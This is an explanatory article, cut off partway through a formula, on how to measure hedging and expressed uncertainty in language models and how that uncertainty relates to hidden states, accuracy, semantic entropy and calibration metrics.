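# Hedging and uncertainty in language-model embeddings: how to measure them and whether they reflect calibrated belief

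## Hedging, confidence and the vectors inside a language model

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its answers often contain hedges, which linguists also call epistemic markers. These are words and phrases such as "perhaps", "I think" or "I am not sure" that signal how sure a speaker is. When a person hedges, listeners usually assume they are unsure. To find out whether a language model's hedges should be read the same way, researchers have compared its words with how often it is right and with the numbers it computes while producing those words.

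Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, compare two answers to a question asking for the 29th largest city in England, "Bournemouth" and "Hmm, maybe Bournemouth". Both make the same claim, so if one is wrong the other is too, but they differ in how probable a listener would think the claim is after hearing them. Ji and colleagues define the uncertainty of the wording as one minus that probability. A text's *expressed uncertainty* is how unsure it sounds to a reader. One form of it is *stated confidence*, a number or fixed category that the model gives when asked.

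The model's own uncertainty has to be measured separately. A common method is to ask the model the same question many times, with some randomness in how it picks words, and see whether its answers agree. *Semantic entropy* measures the spread of those answers after grouping the ones that mean the same thing, so "Bournemouth" and "It's Bournemouth" count as one answer. This method only infers the model's internal uncertainty from its outputs, while other methods read the model's internal numbers directly.

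A model's *empirical accuracy* on a question is the share of repeated samples in which it answers correctly.

These quantities can differ. Suppose a model answers "Bournemouth" in 95 out of 100 samples, and that answer is wrong. The model is very consistent but almost always mistaken. If it said "Bournemouth" without a hedge, it would express its internal state accurately but mislead the person asking. "Maybe Bournemouth" would serve that person better, even though it would misdescribe the model's internal state. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports a similar mismatch in four real models, with correlations of only about 0.3 to 0.4 between their stated confidence and a calibrated measure of their internal confidence.

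### Calibration, discrimination and faithfulness

*Calibration* is agreement between confidence and the rate of correct answers. A model is calibrated at 70% confidence if, over a large set of answers given that confidence, 70% are right. *Discrimination* is how well a confidence score ranks correct answers above incorrect ones. A model can be calibrated without discriminating well. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) describes a score that gives every answer a confidence of 0.6 when 60% of the answers are right. This score is perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding which answers to check.

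*Faithfulness* compares the uncertainty a model expresses with its internal uncertainty, whether or not the answer is right. The definition comes from *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (Yona et al., 2024), in which "I am confident" should mean that the model would probably give the same answer if asked again. The consistent but mistaken model above would be faithful if it answered without hedging. The paper applies the definition to each assertion separately. If a reply calls Barack Obama an American politician and then adds "I think he was born in 1961, but I'm not sure", only the second assertion is hedged, so the model's internal confidence should be low only for that one.

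Whether a hedge is faithful also depends on who interprets it. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, point out that a model could use "perhaps" consistently but differently from people, for example whenever its confidence is high. A human reader would find this unfaithful, but someone who had learned how the model uses the word could still infer its confidence.

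### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A language model processes text as tokens, which may be whole words, fragments of words, punctuation marks or line breaks. For each token, the model first looks up a vector, a list of typically thousands of numbers. It then passes these vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron) transforms each token's vector separately.

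Neither operation overwrites the vector. Each adds its result to what is already there:

new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) built their account of these models around this running total, the *residual stream*, in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. A *hidden state* is the value of the residual stream at one token and one layer. A single answer therefore produces a grid of hidden states, one for each token at each layer, and anyone who reports a finding about "the model's representation" has to specify which of them they used.

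The position matters because attention gives each hidden state access only to the text up to that point. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) studied Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google whose last layer is number 61. The prompt contained a question, the model's answer, a line break and a request for a confidence rating, and it ended with a colon, after which the model had to name a confidence category. The hidden state at the colon can reflect the request, but any confidence information at the line break must have formed without it.

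### Three things called embeddings

The word "embedding" has three meanings in this literature, and a study of hedging can go wrong by sliding between them.

A *text embedding* is a single vector that a separate encoder model produces for a whole finished text. Texts that read alike get similar vectors. These vectors reflect hedging. Ji and colleagues compared sentence embeddings of answers with those of typical uncertain phrases, and the similarities correlated highly with the uncertainty scores that a language model acting as a judge gave the same answers. But suppose two models both write "Hmm, maybe Bournemouth". One does so because its samples are spread over six cities, and the other because it opens every reply that way. The text is identical, so the encoder returns the same vector for both, and no analysis of text embeddings alone can recover the cause of the hedge.

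Papers also often use "embedding" for a hidden state, which belongs to the model writing the text and could differ from one model to another. Hidden states can hold information that the text doesn't express. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work that found such signals about truth and about whether a question had an answer. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes a case where a model's stated confidence ranked right and wrong answers little better than chance. On the same items, linear probes (small models that predict a property from hidden states) scored between 0.6 and 0.8, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. The hidden states therefore did carry a signal, though it was weak at the lower end of that range.

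The *vocabulary vectors*, or unembedding vectors, turn hidden states into words. The model stores one for every token it can produce. Write h for the hidden state after the last layer and u(y) for the vocabulary vector of token y. The probability that y comes next is

P(y) = exp(h · u(y)) / Σ exp(h · u(w)),

where the dot stands for multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products, and the sum runs over every token w in the vocabulary. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) uses this formula as its definition of a language model.

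Adding a vector v to h changes the logarithm of the ratio P("maybe") / P("Bournemouth") by exactly v · (u("maybe") − u("Bournemouth")), because the denominators in the formula cancel. An increase of 2 makes "maybe" about seven times more likely relative to "Bournemouth". So it is easy to find a vector that produces more hedging at the last layer, because any vector that favours the token "maybe" will do it, even if it has nothing to do with doubt. In earlier layers the link to particular words is less direct, since the rest of the network still has to process the added vector.

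### Concepts as directions

Most work on hedging in hidden states assumes that concepts correspond to directions. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) sets out a simple form of this assumption, in which a hidden state is a sum of vectors, one for each concept present. If hedging has such a vector, moving a hidden state along it should make the text more hedged, and measuring how far a hidden state already lies along it should indicate how hedged the text will be. Much of the idea's appeal comes from a 2013 finding that the difference between the word vectors for "king" and "queen" is roughly the same as the difference between those for "man" and "woman", as if one direction represented gender.

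Researchers dispute how far this generalises. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version of the hypothesis, that every feature a network uses is a direction, from a weak version, that some are. The strong version looks false because of counterexamples such as the days of the week, which language models represent in a circle. The weak version is almost impossible to refute, because its defenders can answer any counterexample by saying they didn't mean that feature. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) also treats the hypothesis as a family of claims.

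Lee and colleagues propose to test it one case at a time, for a named model, a named place in the network, a defined feature and a given dataset. How the feature is defined can determine the result. They cite experiments on a small model that other researchers had trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white stone were 62 to 75% accurate. When the researchers relabelled the same stones as "mine" and "yours", accuracy rose to 99%. Someone looking for an "uncertainty" direction must likewise choose whether to label answers that contain a hedge, answers that vary between samples or answers that are wrong.

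The survey also distinguishes between a feature that an observer can read from a hidden state and one that the model uses to produce its output. A successful probe shows only that the feature can be read. To show that the model uses it, a researcher has to change the hidden state and see whether the output changes accordingly. Mathematical results about one layer also do not carry over to the others. The theorems in this area concern the last layer, while experiments usually find the clearest directions in the middle of the network, and nobody has a settled explanation for the mismatch. The idea that a direction represents hedging is best treated as a working hypothesis and checked in each model.

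### Early evidence: trained confidence and imitated usage

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, were the first to show a language model stating calibrated confidence in its own answers. They trained GPT-3 on about 10,000 addition and subtraction problems, each paired with GPT-3's own answer, to state a confidence equal to its accuracy on that type of problem. They then tested it on questions with several right answers, such as naming any prime below 208. On these questions, the average squared difference between stated confidence and outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong) was 22.0 on a percentage scale, against 34.1 for giving the same confidence every time. On multiplication and division it was 15.5, no better than the 15.3 for giving the same confidence every time.

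The training labels make this hard to interpret as self-knowledge. Every problem of a type got the same label, so the model could do well by learning which types are hard. Lin and colleagues tested one form of this explanation with a simple model that saw only surface features, such as the number of digits, and it did worse than the trained GPT-3. They also trained a probe on text embeddings of the question-answer pairs. It beat the surface-feature model on multiplication and division (14.0 against 17.7, where lower is better) but lost to it on questions with several answers (31.2 against 29.7), and they called the evidence for pre-existing internal features tentative. They also noted that a model could be calibrated just by imitating a calibrated person.

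*Navigating the Grey Area* (Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto, 2023) focuses on imitation. The study put expressions of certainty or uncertainty in the prompt and let the model finish the sentence, as in "What is the capital of France? I think it's...". It used 50 of these markers and four sets of trivia questions to measure how often GPT-3 answered correctly. If models treated markers as people are supposed to, GPT-3 would have been more accurate after confident wording. Instead, accuracy averaged 47% after markers of uncertainty and 40% after markers of certainty. On one dataset, accuracy was 42% after "I'm certain it's" and 56% after "I would need to double check but maybe it's". Verbs that presuppose truth, as in "We realize it's", accounted for most of the drop in accuracy. Five of the six models tested, including GPT-4, did better after hedges than after expressions of certainty, though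 the gap for GPT-4 was small (82% against 79%).

Numerical expressions of confidence were no more reliable. GPT-3 was right 57% of the time on the same dataset after "I'm 90% sure it's", and raising the figure to 100% usually lowered the probability of the correct answer.

Zhou and colleagues looked for an explanation in the Pile, a large public collection of training text. In its section from the Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites, "I'm sure" and "It must be" occurred 280 times per million words in questions and 104 times in answers. "It could be" and "Maybe it's" were more common in answers, with 436 occurrences per million words compared with 222 in questions. For example, a question might include "I'm sure it's a simple error" and get the reply "I think this should work". A model that had learned this pattern would associate hedges with the kind of text in which correct answers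 appear.

The explanation is plausible but rests on a correlation. Zhou and colleagues did not train a model on altered text to see whether the effect would change, and they said only that their results "may suggest" imitation. Their main experiments also used hedges written by the researchers, so it is unclear what happens when a model produces its own. Still, after this result, anyone who takes a model's "maybe" as a report of its internal state needs to show evidence for that reading. Later work has looked for that state directly. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, 2026) found that hidden states in three open models encode both the model's likely accuracy and the confidence it will state, but along nearly perpendicular directions, so the stated confidence may not reflect information the model already has.

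## Scoring how uncertain a text sounds

Researchers need labels for how uncertain a text sounds, both to find a hedging direction from examples of hedged and unhedged text and to test it by scoring what the model writes afterwards. They get these labels from word lists, human raters, trained classifiers, language models acting as judges, or the similarity between a text's embedding and those of typical hedging phrases. These methods can give the same sentence very different scores, partly because they measure slightly different things.

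### The listener's probability

In symbols, the listener-based definition from Ji and colleagues, who call expressed uncertainty "verbal uncertainty", is:

VU(U | C) = 1 − Pr(P | U, C)

Pr(P | U, C) is the probability a listener would give proposition P after hearing the speaker say U in context C, where C might be the question asked. If "Hmm, maybe Bournemouth" leaves a listener thinking there is a 40% chance that Bournemouth is the right city, the answer's verbal uncertainty is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. The listener must go by the wording alone, or a claim they knew to be false would count as uncertain however firmly the speaker made it.

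The formula only works once someone has decided what P is. Ji and colleagues' instructions to their judge model include several answers to a question about which episode of the television series *Criminal Minds* shows the character JJ becoming a profiler. One answer, slightly shortened, is "I think it's season 6, episode 2", and another is "It's season 6, in either the first or second episode". The second answer contains no hedge, but it leaves the listener with roughly even odds between two episodes. If P is "it's episode 2", the verbal uncertainty is about 0.5. If P is "it's one of the two episodes", the verbal uncertainty is close to 0, because the speaker states that flatly.

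Denials raise a similar problem. In a survey that Liu and Cohan used, the median respondent took "highly unlikely" to mean a probability of 5%. If P is "it's Bournemouth", the answer "It's highly unlikely to be Bournemouth" therefore has a verbal uncertainty of 0.95, even though the speaker sounds almost sure. The score drops to 0.05 if P is "it isn't Bournemouth", which is what the speaker asserts. A scale from "almost no chance" to "almost certain" measures how probable an event sounds, so people who sound sure can be at either end.

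### Word lists

The method that needs the least computation is to count words such as "perhaps", "possibly" and "may". It can easily process millions of texts, and anyone can see why a text got its score. It needs rules for negation, because "I have no doubt" contains "doubt" and "I'm not certain" contains "certain". A simple rule reverses a word's meaning if a negation appears just before it. This handles both phrases but fails on "I don't know, maybe Leeds", where "don't" would cancel "maybe". Counting words also causes errors when a word has two meanings, such as "may" and the month of May.

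A word list would find "I think" in one of the two *Criminal Minds* answers. It would find no hedging words in the other, which names two episodes, and would score that answer as fully certain.

In *Measuring Sentence-Level and Aspect-Level (Un)certainty in Science Communications*, Pei and Jurgens (2021) measured how much counting hedges misses. Trained annotators rated the certainty of scientific findings from abstracts and news reports on a six-point scale. The number of hedges correlated only moderately with these ratings (r = 0.55) and accounted for about 30% of their variation. One of their examples, "Further research is necessary to understand whether this is a causal relationship", expresses strong uncertainty but contains no hedge from the list.

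They also found that the effect of uncertainty depends on what is uncertain. Uncertainty about a number, as in "approximately 250 individuals participated in this study", lowered the overall rating only slightly, while uncertainty about whether something is true or will happen, as in "This medicine could possibly cure cancer", lowered it sharply. Simply counting hedge words misses this difference because it gives "approximately" and "possibly" the same weight.

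A language model can replace the list of hedge words. Liu and Cohan had one extract the hedges from each sentence and merge variants of the same phrase. On 300 samples that they had labelled by hand, 97% of the hedges it extracted were correct, and it missed none. This method avoids most problems with negation and unusual phrasing, but it still misses doubt expressed without a hedge.

### Human ratings

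Human raters match the listener-based definition most closely because they are listeners. They would notice that "either the first or second episode" leaves the question open, provided their instructions say which claim to rate. But they are slow, expensive and inconsistent. Pei and Jurgens paid their annotators $15 an hour and gave them an hour of training, followed by four rounds of practice and discussion. Agreement on overall certainty then reached 0.67, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Pei and Jurgens considered this high for the task.

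Crowdsourcing produces more ratings but gives researchers less control over them. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) had language models write answers at five levels of confidence and collected five confidence ratings from 0 to 100 for each of 10,000 answers. The instructions told workers to give refusals a 0, but some workers gave them 100, perhaps because they were rating how firmly the text declined to answer.

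To clean the data, Tao and colleagues identified the workers who consistently gave refusals a 0. For each of the five levels, they took the range within one standard deviation of these workers' average and discarded everyone's ratings outside it. Only 12,762 of 50,000 ratings remained. The filter removed careless answers, but it must also have removed honest disagreement, since the rating of a reader who found a "moderate" sentence very doubtful would have fallen outside the range. Any method tested on this dataset therefore has an easier target than the full range of human opinion.

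### Trained classifiers

A classifier learns to predict human ratings from the whole sentence. Pei and Jurgens trained one based on SciBERT, a language model for scientific text, and its predictions correlated with the ratings at 0.63. A simpler model that used the frequency of every word reached 0.55. A model that used only the frequency of each hedge word reached −0.02, even though the total number of hedges correlates with certainty. The hedge-only model had to learn a separate weight for each hedge, and the dataset may have been too small for that.

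Tao and colleagues trained a small classifier on their ratings and compared it with language models acting as judges. The errors below are the square roots of their reported mean squared errors, in points out of 100. The costs and times are their estimates for scoring answers to SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions.

| Method | Typical error | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained on human ratings | 7.1 | near zero | 1.3 s |
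| Classifier trained on the levels the language models aimed for | 9.2 | near zero | 1.3 s |
| GPT-5, asked directly for a confidence score | 13.5 | $0.53 | 678 s |
| GPT-5, asked how decisive the answer is | 16.7 | $3.12 | 638 s |
| GPT-5-mini, asked how decisive the answer is | 19.6 | $0.67 | 551 s |

The comparison favored the classifier, because its training and test sentences came from the same language models and the same pool of raters. Of the 1,622 test sentences, 988 were at the "moderate" level and only 11 were at the "completely uncertain" level, so the comparison provides little evidence about refusals. Tao and colleagues also asked for training sentences that all gave the same answer with different degrees of confidence, so few would name two possible answers, as in "either the first or second episode". The classifier could easily miss uncertainty expressed that way.

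### Language models as judges

A judge model takes an answer and scores how uncertain it sounds. This method needs no training data and can use the whole sentence, so it is the most convenient option for new kinds of text. Ji and colleagues had Llama 3.1 70B score each answer's decisiveness from 0 to 1, then averaged the scores of several sampled answers to each question.

Their instructions contain scored examples. "I think it's season 6, episode 2" gets 0.8, an answer with three hedges ("I'm not really sure about this", "I think" and "may be") gets 0.6, and the answer that names two episodes gets 0.5. The last answer counts as the least decisive even though it contains no hedge. The judge can handle this answer, which the word list could not, but only because the researchers had decided how to treat such answers and put one in the prompt.

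Liu and Cohan tested eight judges on 800 texts with human ratings and found correlations from 0.51 to 0.68. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best, and newer models were not reliably better: GPT-5 reached 0.55 and GPT-4o 0.64. Gemini 2.0 Flash matched people more closely in another test, which averaged its scores over 110 sentences for each of 16 common phrases, such as "likely" and "we doubt". Each average was within 0.08 of the median human rating, but averaging cancels out errors on individual sentences. When a study labels answers one by one, accuracy should be closer to that in the first test.

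The wording of the prompt also affects the scores. In Tao and colleagues' comparison, GPT-5's typical error differed by about three points between two prompts. Researchers should therefore publish the full prompt, including any scored examples, and keep it fixed throughout a study.

### Similarity to typical phrases

Text embeddings offer a check that doesn't involve asking a model for a score. Ji and colleagues wrote two lists of about 50 phrases each. One expresses the speaker's own uncertainty ("My knowledge on this subject is limited"), and the other expresses uncertainty that everyone shares ("This is still an open question"). An answer's score is the average cosine similarity between its embedding and those of the phrases on a list:

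score(t) = (1/n) Σ cos(e(t), e(pᵢ))

Here e(t) is the embedding of the answer, e(pᵢ) is the embedding of phrase i, and n is the number of phrases. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular.

This method takes little compute and can recognise paraphrases. "Further research is necessary to understand whether this is a causal relationship" should score high, because the second list contains "More research is needed to determine the answer". "I think it's season 6, episode 2" shares some wording with the phrases about guessing, but "either the first or second episode" resembles nothing on either list, so the method would probably miss it. Embeddings also represent a text's topic, so two equally hedged answers can get different scores because one is about a television series and the other is about medical research.

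Ji and colleagues report a high correlation between these scores and their judge's but give no coefficient. In their appendix, they instead selected the most and least uncertain examples with each method, computed a hedging direction from each selection, and measured how closely the directions aligned. The alignment was high from the middle layers of Llama 3.1 8B onwards.

This is useful evidence that the direction doesn't depend on one judge's quirks, but it doesn't show how often the methods agree on individual answers. Both methods may also count refusals as uncertainty. The judge's instructions give a decisiveness of 0 to answers that avoid the question, and the phrase lists include "I simply don't know" and "No idea, sorry". If both methods select many refusals as their uncertain examples, the directions could align for that reason alone.

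### Why one number is too coarse

A single score for "probably" leaves out two kinds of variation. Wang, Lam and colleagues (2024) point out in *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty* that a speaker may use a phrase for a range of probabilities, such as 80 to 100% for "high confidence", and that people interpret the same phrase differently. In the survey Liu and Cohan used, the middle half of respondents placed "improbable" from 5 to 22% and "we believe" from 65 to 85%, but all chose 50% for "about even".

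Wang and colleagues therefore represent each phrase as a Beta distribution, a curve over the probabilities from 0 to 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. For "maybe" they suggest Beta(2, 2), which peaks at 0.5 but has only about 30% of its weight between 0.4 and 0.6. In a calibration analysis, an answer with "maybe" therefore counts partly towards many confidence levels instead of wholly towards 50%. They fitted distributions to one survey of 142 radiologists and another of 123 people, mostly undergraduates. A phrase can mean different things to different groups, so a study should use a survey of people similar to its intended readers.

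Their method assigns distributions to a fixed set of phrases. Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, extend the idea to whole answers, where several hedges can interact. Three language models each score an answer three times, and a Beta distribution is fitted to the nine scores. If m is their mean and v their variance, then

α + β = m(1 − m)/v − 1 and α = m(α + β).

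The sum α + β, called the concentration, is larger when the scores agree. Suppose two answers both have a mean score of 0.7, so the mean alone can't distinguish them. If the standard deviation is 0.1 for one answer and 0.2 for the other, their concentrations are 20 and 4.25.

The concentration is supposed to represent agreement among readers, but the readers here are language models. Yeh and colleagues compared their scores with Tao and colleagues' human ratings and found a correlation of 0.845. This correlation supports the scores but not their spread. The filtering had also already removed much of the disagreement from the human ratings. The test was not fully independent, because the prompt gave the models human confidence ratings, from the same source, for various hedges.

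### Whose doubt is it?

Even an accurate score of how uncertain a text sounds can mislead a study if the hedge isn't about the speaker's confidence in the answer. "You might want to check the date" can be a polite way for a speaker who has no doubt to say that the date is wrong. It's often impossible to tell from the text alone. One test is to imagine a blunter version, "Check the date", and ask whether the speaker now seems more confident or only less polite.

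When a writer reports doubt, the doubt is someone else's. A person who writes "critics say it may fail" could be certain both that critics say so and that they are wrong, but a word list would still count "may" as a hedge. In other cases, the doubt may be partly the writer's. When Tao and colleagues asked language models for moderately confident answers, one result included the statement that a pianist's age "was reportedly 20". "Reportedly" attributes the claim to others, but it also suggests that the writer won't vouch for it.

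"Nobody knows" is different again, because it can be a confident statement about the state of knowledge. Ji and colleagues' two lists, one for the speaker's own uncertainty and one for shared uncertainty, only partly capture this distinction. The shared list includes "I'm not entirely sure about this", and the speaker's list includes "There's no clear consensus on this issue".

Abstentions are the hardest responses to score. "I don't know" gives no answer, so there is no P for the listener to assess. Researchers have to score it by convention, and their conventions conflict. Ji and colleagues' judge gives any answer that avoids the question a decisiveness of 0. Yeh and colleagues tell their models to score an abstention towards 100 if it is a firm statement that there isn't enough information, and towards 0 otherwise. "The passage doesn't give a date" could therefore score at opposite ends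 of the scale in the two studies.

How researchers score abstentions can affect a large share of the data. In Ji and colleagues' results for PopQA, a set of questions that includes many obscure people and works, the model's most likely answer was an abstention 56% of the time, compared with 8% for the trivia questions in TriviaQA. If researchers take the highest-scoring PopQA answers as examples of hedging, they may mostly be collecting refusals.

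### A labelling protocol

The safest approach is to record what kind of statement an answer makes before scoring how confident it sounds. For each answer, the researcher should write down the claim the speaker makes and the level of detail the question asks for, then assign one or more of these codes:

| Code | Example | What to score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain claim | "Bournemouth" | Confidence in the claim |
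| Speaker's doubt | "Maybe Bournemouth" | Confidence in the claim |
| Imprecise answer | "Either Bournemouth or Poole" | Confidence in the whole claim, with the imprecision noted separately |
| Denial | "It's unlikely to be Bournemouth" | Confidence in the denial |
| Politeness | "You might want to check the date" | Confidence in the underlying criticism |
| Reported doubt | "Critics say it may fail" | The speaker's own view, if the text gives one |
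| Shared uncertainty | "Nobody knows" | Confidence that the answer is unknown |
| Abstention | "I don't know" | Nothing |

"I don't know, maybe Leeds" offers an answer, so it belongs under speaker's doubt. A judge model or classifier can then score everything except the abstentions. If several judges are available, the researcher should keep their individual scores as well as the average.

People should check a sample of both the codes and the scores. A random sample will contain few examples of the rarer codes, so the researcher should also draw extra cases of each and include plenty of answers without hedges. Similarly, half of Pei and Jurgens's initial 1,000 findings had no hedges, and they later added 200 random ones to represent ordinary text. At least two people should rate each answer without seeing the automatic score or knowing whether the answer is correct.

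The sample must include enough answers for each code. If people agree with the automatic label on 90% of answers, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points with 300 answers and about 8 with 50. The researcher should report agreement separately for each code, because a method can have high overall agreement and still get nearly every case of reported doubt wrong.

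## Choosing what to compare confidence with, and how to score the match

Once each answer has a score for how sure it sounds, a researcher can compare that score with whether the answer is right, or with how often the model would give the same answer again. These two references can differ completely. The formula that scores the match matters too, because it can change which of two models looks better.

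### Counting correct answers

The simplest thing to compare confidence with is whether one answer is right, written as z = 1 if it is and z = 0 if it isn't. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) generated this answer at a low temperature, which makes the choice of words less random and gives something close to the model's most likely response.

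One graded answer is weak evidence of whether a confidence score was right. A model that answers a question correctly nine times out of ten may get it wrong on the attempt that is graded, and 90% would still have been the right confidence. This chance variation averages out over many questions, but grading mistakes don't. If the grader rejects correct answers because their wording differs from the reference, the model will look more overconfident than it is.

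Empirical accuracy averages the grades of many samples, which reduces the role of luck. Miao and Ungar used 50 samples per question. If the true rate is 0.5, the standard error is about 0.07 with 50 samples and 0.16 with ten, so ten samples can barely distinguish a question the model gets right half the time from one it gets right 70% of the time. Empirical accuracy is also calculated for each question, not for each answer. If a model says "Bournemouth" in half its samples and "Poole" in the other half, both answers get the same score, although at most one is right.

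### The probability of the words

Multiplying the probabilities of an answer's tokens gives the probability of the whole answer:

P(answer | question) = P(y₁ | question) × P(y₂ | question, y₁) × …

Measuring confidence by the probability a model assigns to its whole answer requires neither an answer key nor repeated sampling. However, Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) point out in *U-Space* that this probability depends on the answer's length and wording. A one-token answer with a probability of 0.9 scores 0.9, while a ten-token answer with a probability of 0.9 for each token scores 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. A common correction averages the logarithms of the token probabilities, which would give both answers 0.9. Farquhar and colleagues say this has had some success in practice but has little theoretical justification. It also doesn't remove the effect of wording, because a model may assign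 a high probability to Paris being the answer but split that probability between "Paris" and "It's Paris".

Multiple-choice questions avoid most of this, because one letter is the whole answer. In *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity*, Nikas, Subramani and Mueller (2026) keep only the probabilities of A, B, C and D and rescale them to add up to 1. If the four letters have probabilities 0.30, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.05, the confidence in A becomes 0.60.

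For open questions, a researcher can instead show the model its answer, ask whether it is true, and compute P(True) / (P(True) + P(False)). In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) tried this with a Qwen reasoning model on 1,500 SimpleQA questions. Nearly all the values were close to 0 or 1, and they ranked right answers above wrong ones only slightly better than chance.

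### Agreement and semantic entropy

Sampling the model repeatedly and comparing the meanings of its answers avoids the wording problem. The agreement score of an answer is

agreement = samples that mean the same as the answer / all samples

In Matta and colleagues' test, agreement among 16 samples ranked answers much better than the True/False method did. But the formula doesn't specify how to count refusals. Suppose ten samples contain "Bournemouth" four times, "Poole" once and "I don't know" five times. "Bournemouth" scores 0.4 if the refusals stay in the total. Matta and colleagues leave them out, which would raise the score to 4/5, or 0.8. Liu and Cohan subtract the share of samples that contradict the answer from 1, so "Bournemouth" would score 0.9 if "I don't know" doesn't count as a contradiction.

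Semantic entropy describes the whole spread of answers instead of the support for one. To group the samples by meaning, Farquhar and colleagues had a language model judge whether two answers imply each other, given the question. If pₘ is the probability of group m, then

semantic entropy = −Σ pₘ ln pₘ

The main version of the method estimates pₘ from the token probabilities of the answers in each group. A simpler version uses the share of samples that fall in each group, and Farquhar and colleagues found that it worked about as well.

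Suppose ten samples split into groups of 7, 2 and 1. The entropy is

−(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80 nats

A nat is the unit of entropy when the logarithms are natural. Ten samples have the maximum entropy, ln 10 or about 2.30 nats, when each has a different meaning. If all ten give the same answer, they form a single group with a probability of 1, and since ln 1 is 0, the entropy is 0 whether the answer is right or wrong.

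| Measure | 7 right, 2 and 1 wrong | 10 identical wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness of the most common answer | 1 | 0 |
| Empirical accuracy | 0.7 | 0 |
| Agreement with the most common answer | 0.7 | 1 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.80 | 0 |

Farquhar and colleagues designed the measure to detect errors that change from sample to sample, and they say it doesn't help with errors a model has learned consistently. It still predicted mistakes fairly well across 30 combinations of models and tasks, with an AUROC of 0.790, where 0.5 is chance. A probe on the models' final hidden states reached 0.687.

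The grouping step can also go wrong. Farquhar and colleagues asked a model when a British broadcaster launched its digital service, and some sampled answers were "1998" while others were "1 October 1998". The method put these in separate groups, which raised the measured uncertainty. If ten samples split evenly, the entropy would be 0.69 nats, nearly as high as in the example above, although none of the answers conflict. Refusals cause the opposite error. Ji and colleagues found that questions a model consistently declined to answer had low semantic entropy, which they called an artifact of the measure. Someone who correlates hedging with semantic entropy should therefore analyse refusals separately.

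The choice of reference can also shape the direction itself. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) trained probes on hidden states with semantic entropy as the label. Such a probe learns to predict whether a model's answers will vary, so, like semantic entropy itself, it can't detect mistakes the model makes consistently.

### When sampled answers match accuracy

Agreement among sampled answers would be a good substitute for accuracy if answers with 70% agreement were right 70% of the time. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) tested when this holds. They sampled 50 answers to each question at a temperature of 1, grouped them by meaning, and used the largest group's share of the answers as the model's confidence. They checked whether that group's answer was right. They ran more than 650 evaluations on two sets of mathematics problems and two sets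 of factual questions, using models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters.

Base models, which have only learned to predict the next token in ordinary text, were nearly always well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, and small models did as well as large ones. Models with further training to follow instructions were often overconfident. A comparison of three related versions of Mistral 7B suggests that this overconfidence comes from training on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. The base version and a version trained to imitate example responses were better calibrated than one that had also been trained on such pairs.

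Nakkiran and colleagues attribute the good calibration to how base models learn. Suppose a model has 70% agreement on a set of questions but is right on only 60% of them. It could predict its training text better by moving some probability away from its most likely answer on those questions. If that correction is easy to learn, training should already have made it. But the correction has to start with the first word, so the model needs information about the distribution of its answers before it writes any of them.

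That is plausible for "What is the capital of France?" and implausible for a mathematics problem that takes a page of working. As expected, base models became poorly calibrated on mathematics when they reasoned step by step. They were underconfident. On one set of school problems, the most common answer was almost always right but often only slightly ahead of the others. Nakkiran and colleagues also trained small add-ons to predict a model's distribution of answers from the question alone. Across 15 combinations of model and answer style, calibration was better where the add-on succeeded in predicting that distribution.

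Nakkiran and colleagues proved that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no such correction is left to make, but they assume that training finds every easy correction. They also expect exceptions, such as questions about common misconceptions. The result about further training matters most for hedging studies, because Ji and colleagues found their hedging directions in three instruction-tuned models, and researchers can't assume that agreement equals accuracy in models like these.

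### Three forecasters

The choice of score matters as much as the choice of reference. Consider 100 answers, 60 of them right, and three forecasters who assign confidence to them:

- The *constant* forecaster gives every answer 0.6.
- The *sorting* forecaster gives 0.9 to 60 answers, of which 54 are right, and 0.15 to the other 40, of which 6 are right.
- The *inflated* forecaster makes the same two groups but gives them 0.99 and 0.80.

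| Forecaster | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | Errors among the 60 most confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 | 40% |
| Sorting | 0 | 0.105 | 0.875 | 10% |
| Inflated | 0.314 | 0.279 | 0.875 | 10% |

For the constant forecaster, the last column assumes that ties are broken at random.

### Expected calibration error

*Expected calibration error* (ECE) groups answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, use the formula

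ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |acc_b − conf_b|

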